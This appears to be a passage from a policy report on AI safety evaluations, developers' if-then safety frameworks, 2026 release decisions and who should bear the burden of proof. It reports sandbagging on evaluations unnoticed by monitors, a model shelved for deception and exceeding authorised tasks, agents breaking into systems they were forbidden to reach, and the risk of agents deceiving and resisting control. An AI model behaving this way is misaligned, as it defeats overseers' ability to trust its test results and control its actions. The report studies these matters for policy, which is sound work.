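Factory inspection offers a much worse precedent. In August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified that the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi met SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, including health and safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of whom could not escape because windows were barred and exits were locked. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but that does not excuse certifying the safety of a building that people could not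 get out of. RINA had used a local subcontractor for the inspection. A foreign clothing brand that saw the certificate had little way of knowing how good the inspection was, and an employer that buys audited software is in much the same position.

### When audits lead to improvement

The best evidence in favour of bias audits comes from a follow-up to *Gender Shades*. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products named in the original study, using the same photographs. All three had improved, most of all for darker-skinned women. IBM's error rate for that group had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0%, and the rate for Face++ from 34.5% to 4.1%. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

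This comparison suggests that naming the companies helped, although it was not a controlled experiment and the companies might have improved their products anyway. They also knew what kind of photographs the first study had used, so the improvement may have been smaller for other kinds. Even so, this is a much better outcome than most auditors can point to.

The first audit found harm, but the retest could also clear products, at least in part. The low error rate it reported for Face++ is more convincing than a vendor's announcement because outsiders had chosen the test, had already used it to expose a problem and would have published a bad result.

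Local Law 144 has also had some benefits. It led to the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues criticised, which made it possible to count how many had low ratios or missing data. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) found that some employers stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly people chose among them without the tools.

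A public record is useful only if companies can't choose what goes into it. Employers in New York post the audits on their own websites, and the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the earlier results survive only because researchers had saved copies.

It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some plants were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment shows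 that auditors can report much more honestly under different rules, but not which change mattered most, because payment, assignment and checking all changed together.

Even an independent audit with public results may not be enough to make a company change. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit that ended in 2020 with a highly critical public report. The company promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them, and it was not obliged to adopt any. Goodman and Trehu ask whether an audit can count as a success if its most concrete result is a vague promise. The makers of face-recognition software had a specific fault that engineers could fix, a public test that anyone could repeat, and competitors that might do better on it. Facebook's auditors were asking it to change how it made decisions about politics and speech, which the company probably found much less attractive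 than fixing a software fault.

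## How much rests on the finding that a threshold was not reached?

New York City's audit law attaches no consequence to a poor impact ratio, so an employer can publish one and keep using its hiring software. AI developers have attached consequences to some of their own test results through safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a developer is watching for and the safeguards it will add if a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

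### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its original policy as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". For example, if a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, Anthropic must add stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. If the model can't do this, Anthropic can release it with its existing safeguards.

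It makes sense to reserve the strictest safeguards for models that reach a threshold. Safeguards use computing power and sometimes block legitimate work, so putting the strictest ones on every model would burden the users of weak models for no benefit. But this also means that a developer saves money and time when it concludes that its own model is below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company had to show before it could treat a model as below a threshold. It had to make a convincing case that it had identified the main threats, and its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results even from a version of the model without safety training. It had to forecast, at least informally, whether better elicitation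 would change the results before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not show all of this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

As written, this rule is demanding and favors caution when there is doubt. In practice, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough. The board of directors heard about their decision before the release but did not make it.

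The policy was also much clearer about the lower threshold for weapons than about the higher one, which concerned help for state weapons programmes. Anthropic expected the higher threshold to require stricter safeguards, called ASL-4. It had not yet written them, but had promised to specify them before deploying any model that reached the threshold. Finding that a model was below the higher threshold therefore saved Anthropic much more work, and less predictable work, than finding that it was below the lower one.

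### Did the published results support the conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. The models often seemed to do well on the evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the companies seldom explained why a model with such results was not dangerous.

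For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have put them at its High threshold. It published the results of four biology tests of o3. OpenAI noted that one test was becoming too easy, and on the other three o3 matched or beat the human experts. OpenAI did not explain how it concluded from these results that o3 was still below the threshold, or what score would have led it to conclude otherwise.

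Google DeepMind reported the results of six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one set of biology tests had become too easy to rule anything out, but did not repeat this warning when it reported on its next models.

Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. On one set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did, although Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable. On Google DeepMind's only test of AI research, its model's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts.

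None of this shows that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, and he allowed that the companies might have had good reasons for some choices they had not explained. But readers could not check how the companies got from the scores to their conclusions, and a developer relies on that step when it releases a model without further safeguards.

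The 2026 system cards address part of the criticism. OpenAI published cut-offs for the biology tests it used to rate GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic stated which virology scores it would treat as notable for Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI's hacking assessments answer the question even better, because readers can see what led the company to give a different rating. It had placed Sol below Critical mainly because Sol never produced a complete working attack on well-defended software. Its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It also worked out how an ordinary user of a well-protected operating system could gain full control of it. OpenAI then rated Astra as Critical, so the lack of a complete attack had evidently been a real criterion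 in Sol's lower rating.

The criticism still applies where the conclusion depends on an overall judgement, and Mowshowitz's complaint about the Mythos 5.2 decision is much the same as Stein-Perlman's.

### From "below the threshold" to "cannot rule out"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, although it had not found that Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the safeguards, and that it might remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. In a longer report, Anthropic explained that it "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards because Opus 4 had done much better than Sonnet 3.7 on key tests.

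Anthropic fairly described this as a precaution, but its policy left it little choice. Under version 2.2, a model that Anthropic could not show to be below the threshold had to get the stronger safeguards. The rule worked as intended, and Anthropic added software that monitors prompts and answers and blocks a narrow class of dangerous material. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, so that stealing the model's weights would take a long time.

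Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in the same launch without the new safeguards because it judged that the model was below the threshold. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had repeatedly said Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which does not show that it was weak enough to be below the threshold.

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT Agent, a model that could browse the web and run code for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as High for biological and chemical risks, although OpenAI admits in it that it has no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI also acknowledged that its evaluations gave only a lower bound on what the model could do. It repeated the wording about definitive evidence when it released a GPT-5 model later that summer.

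Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing ChatGPT Agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though he could not say for sure that it was dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends this approach to other developers.

The new classification may have had little to do with the scores. *ChatGPT Agent*, a follow-up to Stein-Perlman's review, reports that the model performed similarly to earlier ones like o3, which OpenAI had kept below High. If so, OpenAI mainly changed how it treated its own doubt. A developer that sees a 9.5% chance of a dangerous capability, as in the earlier example of a test with 60% sensitivity, can truthfully write both that it has no definitive evidence of the capability and that it cannot rule the capability out. The safeguards that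 users get therefore depend on whether the developer's framework requires them when the capability cannot be ruled out or only when there is definitive evidence of it.

### A threshold that became hard to rule out

By early 2026, the same difficulty applied to a threshold for AI research. Anthropic's policy defined this threshold, AI R&D-4, as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The danger is that a model doing so much of the research could sabotage it or pursue aims of its own. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks of this kind and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

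Anthropic originally planned to rule out this threshold with an easier test, which measured whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The test could rule out the threshold only as long as models failed it.

Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. It had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

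This made a mistaken negative finding matter much less, because a report on sabotage risk covers a good deal of what Anthropic would have owed if the model had crossed the threshold. Writing a report also takes far less money and time than protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service, which is roughly what Anthropic would have needed to do at the next threshold up.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. In the announcement, it wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so "we can no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". The tests were not enough for a strong argument that the risks were high either, and Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more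 powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic had also hoped to use its thresholds to persuade others. When a model crossed one, the company planned to show the evidence to governments and competitors and ask them to act too. This mostly did not happen. Anthropic explained that its own uncertainty was reason enough to add safeguards but made a weak case for asking anyone else to. A company that has already decided to be careful can act on "cannot rule out", but that finding is much less likely to convince a government with other priorities or a competitor that would lose money by agreeing.

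### The incentive not to cross a threshold

Williams and Freund report an argument for Anthropic's new policy that also bears on how to read the old one. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. Anthropic says this gave it an incentive not to declare such a threshold crossed.

This candid admission makes the earlier negative findings at the higher thresholds somewhat weaker as evidence, because a finding is more convincing if whoever reports it would have reported the opposite just as willingly. The admission does not show that Anthropic got any particular decision wrong. With Opus 4, the company conceded that it could not rule a threshold out, and it later wrote that it had been able to add the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. For the higher thresholds, by contrast,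 Anthropic cites the think tank RAND, which considers its own strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes crossing a threshold less burdensome for the developer, which reduces the incentive to find that the threshold was not reached. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

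Anthropic's own commitments for the novel weapons threshold are much weaker than what it recommends for the industry. Both appear in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, before Anthropic applied the threshold to Mythos 5.2. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. It will also identify the most worrying ways to make such weapons and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security good enough to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not.

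Under those terms, a finding that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold would have meant wider safeguards and more work with governments, but would not by itself have stopped the release.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. They feared that Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They came to see the policy more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. But they pointed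 out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

On balance, they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. That is a reasonable judgement of the policy, but the public still lost something. A company that has promised to pause has to explain itself if it goes ahead, whereas a company that has promised to publish a Risk Report keeps its promise by publishing it, even if the report is worrying.

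Some negative findings still matter a great deal under the new policy. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research or are about to. The requirement for an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report covers only the same models, although the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can ask for a review at any time. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

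### Thresholds that move

A negative finding depends on where the threshold is, and Anthropic moved several of its thresholds in 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold, although two weeks earlier it had been very hard to rule out that a model had reached it. The policy kept only a much higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

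In July, Anthropic clarified how it would apply the higher threshold. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress while other problems, such as a shortage of computing power, halved it, the overall pace would stay the same and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that such a trend might well continue without speeding up, and the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the model in this example would already be doing as much for AI research as one that would have crossed the threshold in better conditions.

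The threshold for novel weapons changed in May. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The May version requires a model to substitute for a world-leading specialist, which is a higher bar because a model could help a team a lot without replacing such a person. The May version is also lower in one respect, because it includes weapons that would do about as much damage as COVID-19.

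Anthropic publishes these changes and explains them, and it makes sense to replace a badly designed threshold. But because the threshold for novel weapons changed between February and November, a finding in February that a model was below it doesn't mean the same thing as that finding in November.

### When tests did change a release

Stein-Perlman doubted in 2025 that test results would have much effect on what companies did. Some decisions in 2026 count against him.

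In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software, because the model was so good at hacking. No threshold required this, since hacking had never been one of the formal thresholds in Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 no longer mentioned it. One of the company's most restrictive release decisions therefore came from a positive finding outside its if-then framework. The restriction on this class of model was also fairly short, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June.

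OpenAI followed its framework more closely with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for hacking. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was Critical, and on September 3 it released the model to the public with tighter limits on advanced hacking work.

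OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning. The Critical rating placed burdens on the company, including delays and the use of a lot of computing power for monitoring. It changed how OpenAI released Astra but did not prevent the release.

The release also depended on new negative findings about the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. There were other layers of protection for the requests that got through. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to access forbidden systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but it leaves open how many tests there were and how closely they resembled real use.

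One result in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes future negative findings harder to trust. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on evaluations without being noticed, the model did so even though the company's monitors could read its written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions and that it broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall. But a developer trying to show that a similarly capable model is below a threshold now has to worry more about whether the model underperformed on purpose.

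Anthropic has also moved from arguing that its models lack dangerous abilities to arguing that it can control them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

The clearest case of a test stopping a release came at the end of September. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people had asked. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than the previous version on two evaluations, which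 tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported what it had done.

These tests measured how the model behaves, not what it can do. They show that OpenAI will give up a launch over a bad result, which is important evidence against the view that safety testing is only for show, but not that a capability threshold would have had the same effect. OpenAI could also keep offering the earlier Astra, so it lost only an improved version.

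### How often was the negative finding decisive?

The table lists nine well-documented decisions.

| Model | What the developer concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Below the threshold for helping novices make weapons | Released it with standard safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out that threshold | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence that it was High | Released it with High safeguards |
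| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Below the AI research threshold, with growing difficulty | Released it and published a sabotage report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very good at hacking; no formal threshold | Gave it only to selected organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High for hacking, below Critical | Released it with High safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical for hacking | Released it after delays, with stronger safeguards |
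| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse than its predecessor on two tests of behaviour | Did not release it |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Below the novel weapons threshold | Released it with existing kinds of safeguards |

In these cases, findings about capability thresholds determined which safeguards came with a model and sometimes when it was released, but no finding determined by itself whether the public would get the model. Four of the nine decisions involved a finding that a model was below a threshold. That finding mattered most for Sonnet 4 and Sol. It mattered less for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic published the sabotage report anyway, and for Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic already had extra restrictions on sensitive biology and had promised only modest additions.

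Sol is the most troubling of the four. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, but it had rated Sol below Critical and so did not have to apply them. In July, agents in its internal tests broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and Sol's rating did not cause it. But the attack happened during development, when a Critical rating would have made the most difference, and OpenAI introduced many of the stricter controls only afterwards.

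These nine cases are unusual. They involve the most capable models of their time, and several became well known because the decision was difficult. Most releases involve weaker models, far below the higher thresholds, and for those a negative finding probably settles the decision without anyone outside the company noticing. The finding is also most likely to be right for these weaker models.

It is much harder to tell how far competition and commercial aims influenced the decisions, because companies rarely publish that part of their reasoning. Developers have been most willing to admit that they could not rule out a danger when they could afford the safeguards, as with Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. When the required safeguards looked impossible for one company to provide, Anthropic changed the requirement. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical is an exception, because the company accepted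 delays and expensive monitoring. But OpenAI had a way to release the model within weeks, which would have made the rating easier to accept.

Outside testers have been careful not to decide for developers whether a model is safe enough to release, though in principle they could. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests some of the most advanced models before release, states that it does not designate systems as safe. A developer can report that the institute examined its model, and even that the institute found nothing alarming, but the developer must still make the safety judgement itself.

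## Who should bear the burden of proof, and how heavy should it be?

A developer that judges the safety of its own model also decides what evidence to collect and how much is enough. Many people think someone else should decide, but their proposals are hard to compare because they often mix up three questions: who has to supply the evidence, how strong it has to be, and what happens while the matter is undecided.

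The history of US drug law shows why the last question matters. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. A year later, Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. This gave companies the burden of proof, meaning that they had to supply the evidence and would lose if it was insufficient. But a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress changed this default, and companies have since had to wait for the FDA's approval.

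The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden, can vary just as much. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares several versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they are certain of it. The principle has more than 20 definitions. The table compares three of them with "permissionless innovation", a rival idea that the writer Adam Thierer popularized.

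| Position | Who must supply the evidence | How strong it must be | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Not stated | Governments can act against serious or irreversible threats without full scientific certainty | Governments should not put off cost-effective protection |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Whoever wants to go ahead | Not stated | People take precautions |
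| Blackwelder, an environmental campaigner, 2002 | Whoever wants to go ahead | Scientific evidence that the damage will not occur | The activity does not go ahead |
| Thierer, 2016 | Whoever objects | A compelling case that serious harm will follow | The activity goes ahead |

Someone who supports "the precautionary principle" could hold any of the first three positions, which differ widely. Blackwelder's standard is stricter than the one for a criminal conviction, which Kaivanto puts at between 99% and 100% certainty.

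### Why the standard depends on the cost of error

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide whether the remaining chance of error is small enough, and this depends on how bad an error would be. For example, Rudner argued that we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

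Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly leaves the safety judgement to developers.

In 2000, Heather Douglas showed why it is hard to separate the two jobs. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times and disagreed about how many tumours they showed. The last review, which the paper industry commissioned, found fewer cancers than the first two. A pathologist who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm may be more likely to count a borderline slide as cancer. Any probability calculated from those counts then reflects the pathologist's view of which mistake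 is worse.

AI evaluators make similar choices. OpenAI goes by the majority of its three biology tests, but a company more worried about missing a danger could have required the model to fall short on all three. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses a related choice, between a less burdensome evaluation and a more burdensome one that may reveal more. When the evidence on what each can reveal is ambiguous, someone has to make a value judgement about whether the difference matters for the risk. Evaluators should at least publish such choices, because the people who would suffer from a mistake may disagree with them.

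### A simple rule for release

Suppose that releasing a system brings a gain *G* if the system is safe and a loss *L* if it is dangerous, and that keeping it back brings neither. If *q* is the probability that it is dangerous, the average result of releasing it is

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*,

which is above zero only if

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss would be four times the gain, the developer should release the model only if the probability of danger is below 20%. If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the limit is 1%. In the earlier example, a negative result from a test with 95% sensitivity left a 1.3% chance that the model was dangerous. The developer could truthfully say it was almost 99% sure the model was safe, but under the 1% limit it still should not release the model.

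A test with a sensitivity of just over 96% would have brought the probability below 1%. The developer could still add a second, weaker test with 60% sensitivity. If the model passed that too, the probability would fall to about 0.6%, provided that the two tests miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons.

Kaur uses the same rule in the form of odds, which makes it easier to see how much work a test has to do. If *p* is the probability of danger before the test, a negative result must divide the odds of danger by more than

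(*L* / *G*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

| Probability of danger before testing | Loss is 4 times the gain | Loss is 99 times the gain | Loss is 999 times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No test needed | 5.2 | 53 |
| 20% | 1 | 25 | 250 |
| 50% | 4 | 99 | 999 |

A negative result from the test with 95% sensitivity divides the odds of danger by 19, and one from the weaker test divides them by 2.4. When the loss is 99 times the gain, a negative result from the better test is enough to justify release for someone who initially put the probability of danger at 5%, but not for someone who put it at 20%. They could therefore disagree about the release even if they agreed about the result, the quality of the test and the stakes.

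### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. Suppose a release would bring the developer and the public a gain of 1 each, while a disaster would bring the developer a loss of 2 and the public a loss of 97. A developer that counted only its own gains and losses would accept up to a 33% chance of disaster. If it counted everyone's, the limit would be 2%. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the standard, even if the developer is honest about its evidence.

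The rule also assumes a single, final choice between releasing a system and withholding it. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers if something goes wrong, but it cannot withdraw published weights. A limited release can also reduce the harm from a mistake. If a trial with selected users would bring a tenth of the gain and risk only a hundredth of the loss, the limit in the second example rises from 1% to 9.2%, and the model with a 1.3% chance of danger qualifies.

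Kaivanto recommends something similar, a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies try out a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while a regulator watches. Kaivanto thinks this suits particular uses of a general-purpose AI model better than the model itself. It would also offer little protection against harm that a single user could cause.

Another option is to add safeguards, which requires deciding how much to spend on them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists this decision as one of three difficult value judgements in setting an acceptable level of risk. The other two are how to weigh harms against benefits and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these.

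The uncertainty can be severe, since nobody can look up the probability that a new model will help someone design a weapon. Sometimes this doesn't matter. If experts can say only that the chance of danger is between 0.1% and 5%, a developer willing to accept a 20% chance can go ahead, but one willing to accept only 1% still doesn't know what to do. More testing may narrow the range. But if the tests can't tell dangerous systems from safe ones, or people don't trust the testers, everyone has to rely on their own view of the odds and the stakes. Kaivanto expects this to divide the public into a camp that wants to prohibit the technology and one that wants to allow it.

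### Should developers have to prove safety?

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of serious risk and that developers of high-risk AI show that they are below it. This is normal in some dangerous industries. The designer of a nuclear reactor in the United States, for example, has to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Putting the burden of proof on developers also seems fair, because they profit from the model, can test it most thoroughly and know how it was made.

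Another reason is that a good record can mislead. Wasil and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's rockets on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman pointed out that those flights did not guarantee the next one would be safe, because nobody fully understood why the damage was happening.

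The main difficulty is that AI developers may be unable to supply the proof. Engineers can't run a reactor for 10,000 years to see how often the core melts, so they calculate the rate from what they know about the pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has a comparable account of how a large language model works.

Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the risk that AI-enabled biological weapons create a major threat to global security. A developer can't show that the risk is this low by repeated testing. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful answers, one half the other, and calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent requests without a harmful answer would not double the odds in favour of the lower one. The rate of harmful answers is also different from the probability of a catastrophe.

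Wasil and colleagues therefore want developers to supply evidence about a model's internal workings and training as well as its behaviour. But in 2024 they knew of no research on internal workings that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. They regard a poorly understood system as a risk in itself. Poor understanding is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

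Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, would not let developers try to prove the safety of AI agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. Such an agent could have reason to deceive people and resist their control, and tests would probably not reveal this. The paper concludes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

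If dangerous agents pass a test as often as safe ones do, passing it is no evidence of safety, and an agent that had a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test still has a 20% chance afterward. This argument has become more plausible since 2024, because GPT-6 Astra was able to underperform unnoticed when OpenAI told it to. But the argument requires that the agent can hide what it would do. A program that only ranks job applicants has no plans to hide, so an auditor can learn a lot by testing it.

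### Should critics have to show added risk?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts more of the burden on people who want restrictions. It argues that models whose weights anyone can download should be judged by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what people could already do with existing technology or closed models. Withholding a model does not protect anyone if the model only repeats what is in an online encyclopaedia. In the release rule, this means that *L* should include only losses that would not have happened anyway.

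Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse. They checked whether each study identified the threat, the existing risk and defences, the risk added by open models, how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and the study's own assumptions. Six of the seven were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues note that these gaps do not make the studies wrong, but do leave them insufficient to show that open models increase the risk. They would consider further restrictions once research had reduced the uncertainty and shown an added risk large enough to worry about.

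Critics can sometimes meet this standard. Kapoor and colleagues themselves concluded that open models had considerably increased the risk of sexual images made without the consent of the people in them. People had long been able to make such images with software such as Photoshop, but the models made it much easier for those without special skills. By then, though, there had been real victims, and a critic worried about a pandemic can't wait for the same kind of evidence.

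On biological weapons, they cited two studies in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the necessary information compared with the internet. Those results don't rule out a real difference, and neither does the later trial of 153 novices.

Their assessment of hacking shows how quickly such a judgement can go out of date. In early 2024, they judged that open models that search for software flaws added little risk. They stated their assumptions clearly, including that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption has been much harder to rely on since GPT-6 Astra successfully attacked a well-protected browser, although Astra is a closed model and so does not refute what they wrote about open ones.

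The assessed risk also depends on what a new model is compared with. If each developer compares its new model with the last one on the market, each release may seem to add very little risk. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI, would show the total increase.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. The method is very useful for finding out whether a feared harm is new. It is much weaker as a rule for deciding who wins when evidence is missing, especially for open models, because their release cannot be undone.

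### Who pays for waiting?

Demanding more evidence can be a way of putting off a decision. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this along with similar statements about climate change and AI. It also quotes S. J. Green, who led research at British American Tobacco and helped it play down the dangers of smoking, but later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

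People have demanded more evidence of both kinds of harm in this report. Members of Congress from California opposed a state bill on advanced AI partly because there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are harder to measure than others. For example, developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group, but the model may still describe that group in subtly different terms.

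They ask for different amounts of evidence for different kinds of rules. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a rule that limits what developers may do with their systems. But it is a reason to adopt rules that make developers register their models, assess risks and report incidents, because those rules produce the missing evidence. This is sensible, and it fits the release rule, since an unnecessary reporting duty does much less harm than an unnecessary ban.

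Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the downside of registration practically negligible, since paperwork that is trivial for a large company may not be for a small one. The historical examples are also somewhat one-sided. Tobacco and climate change are famous because the people who asked for more evidence were wrong, but in other cases people have asked for it in good faith and been right.

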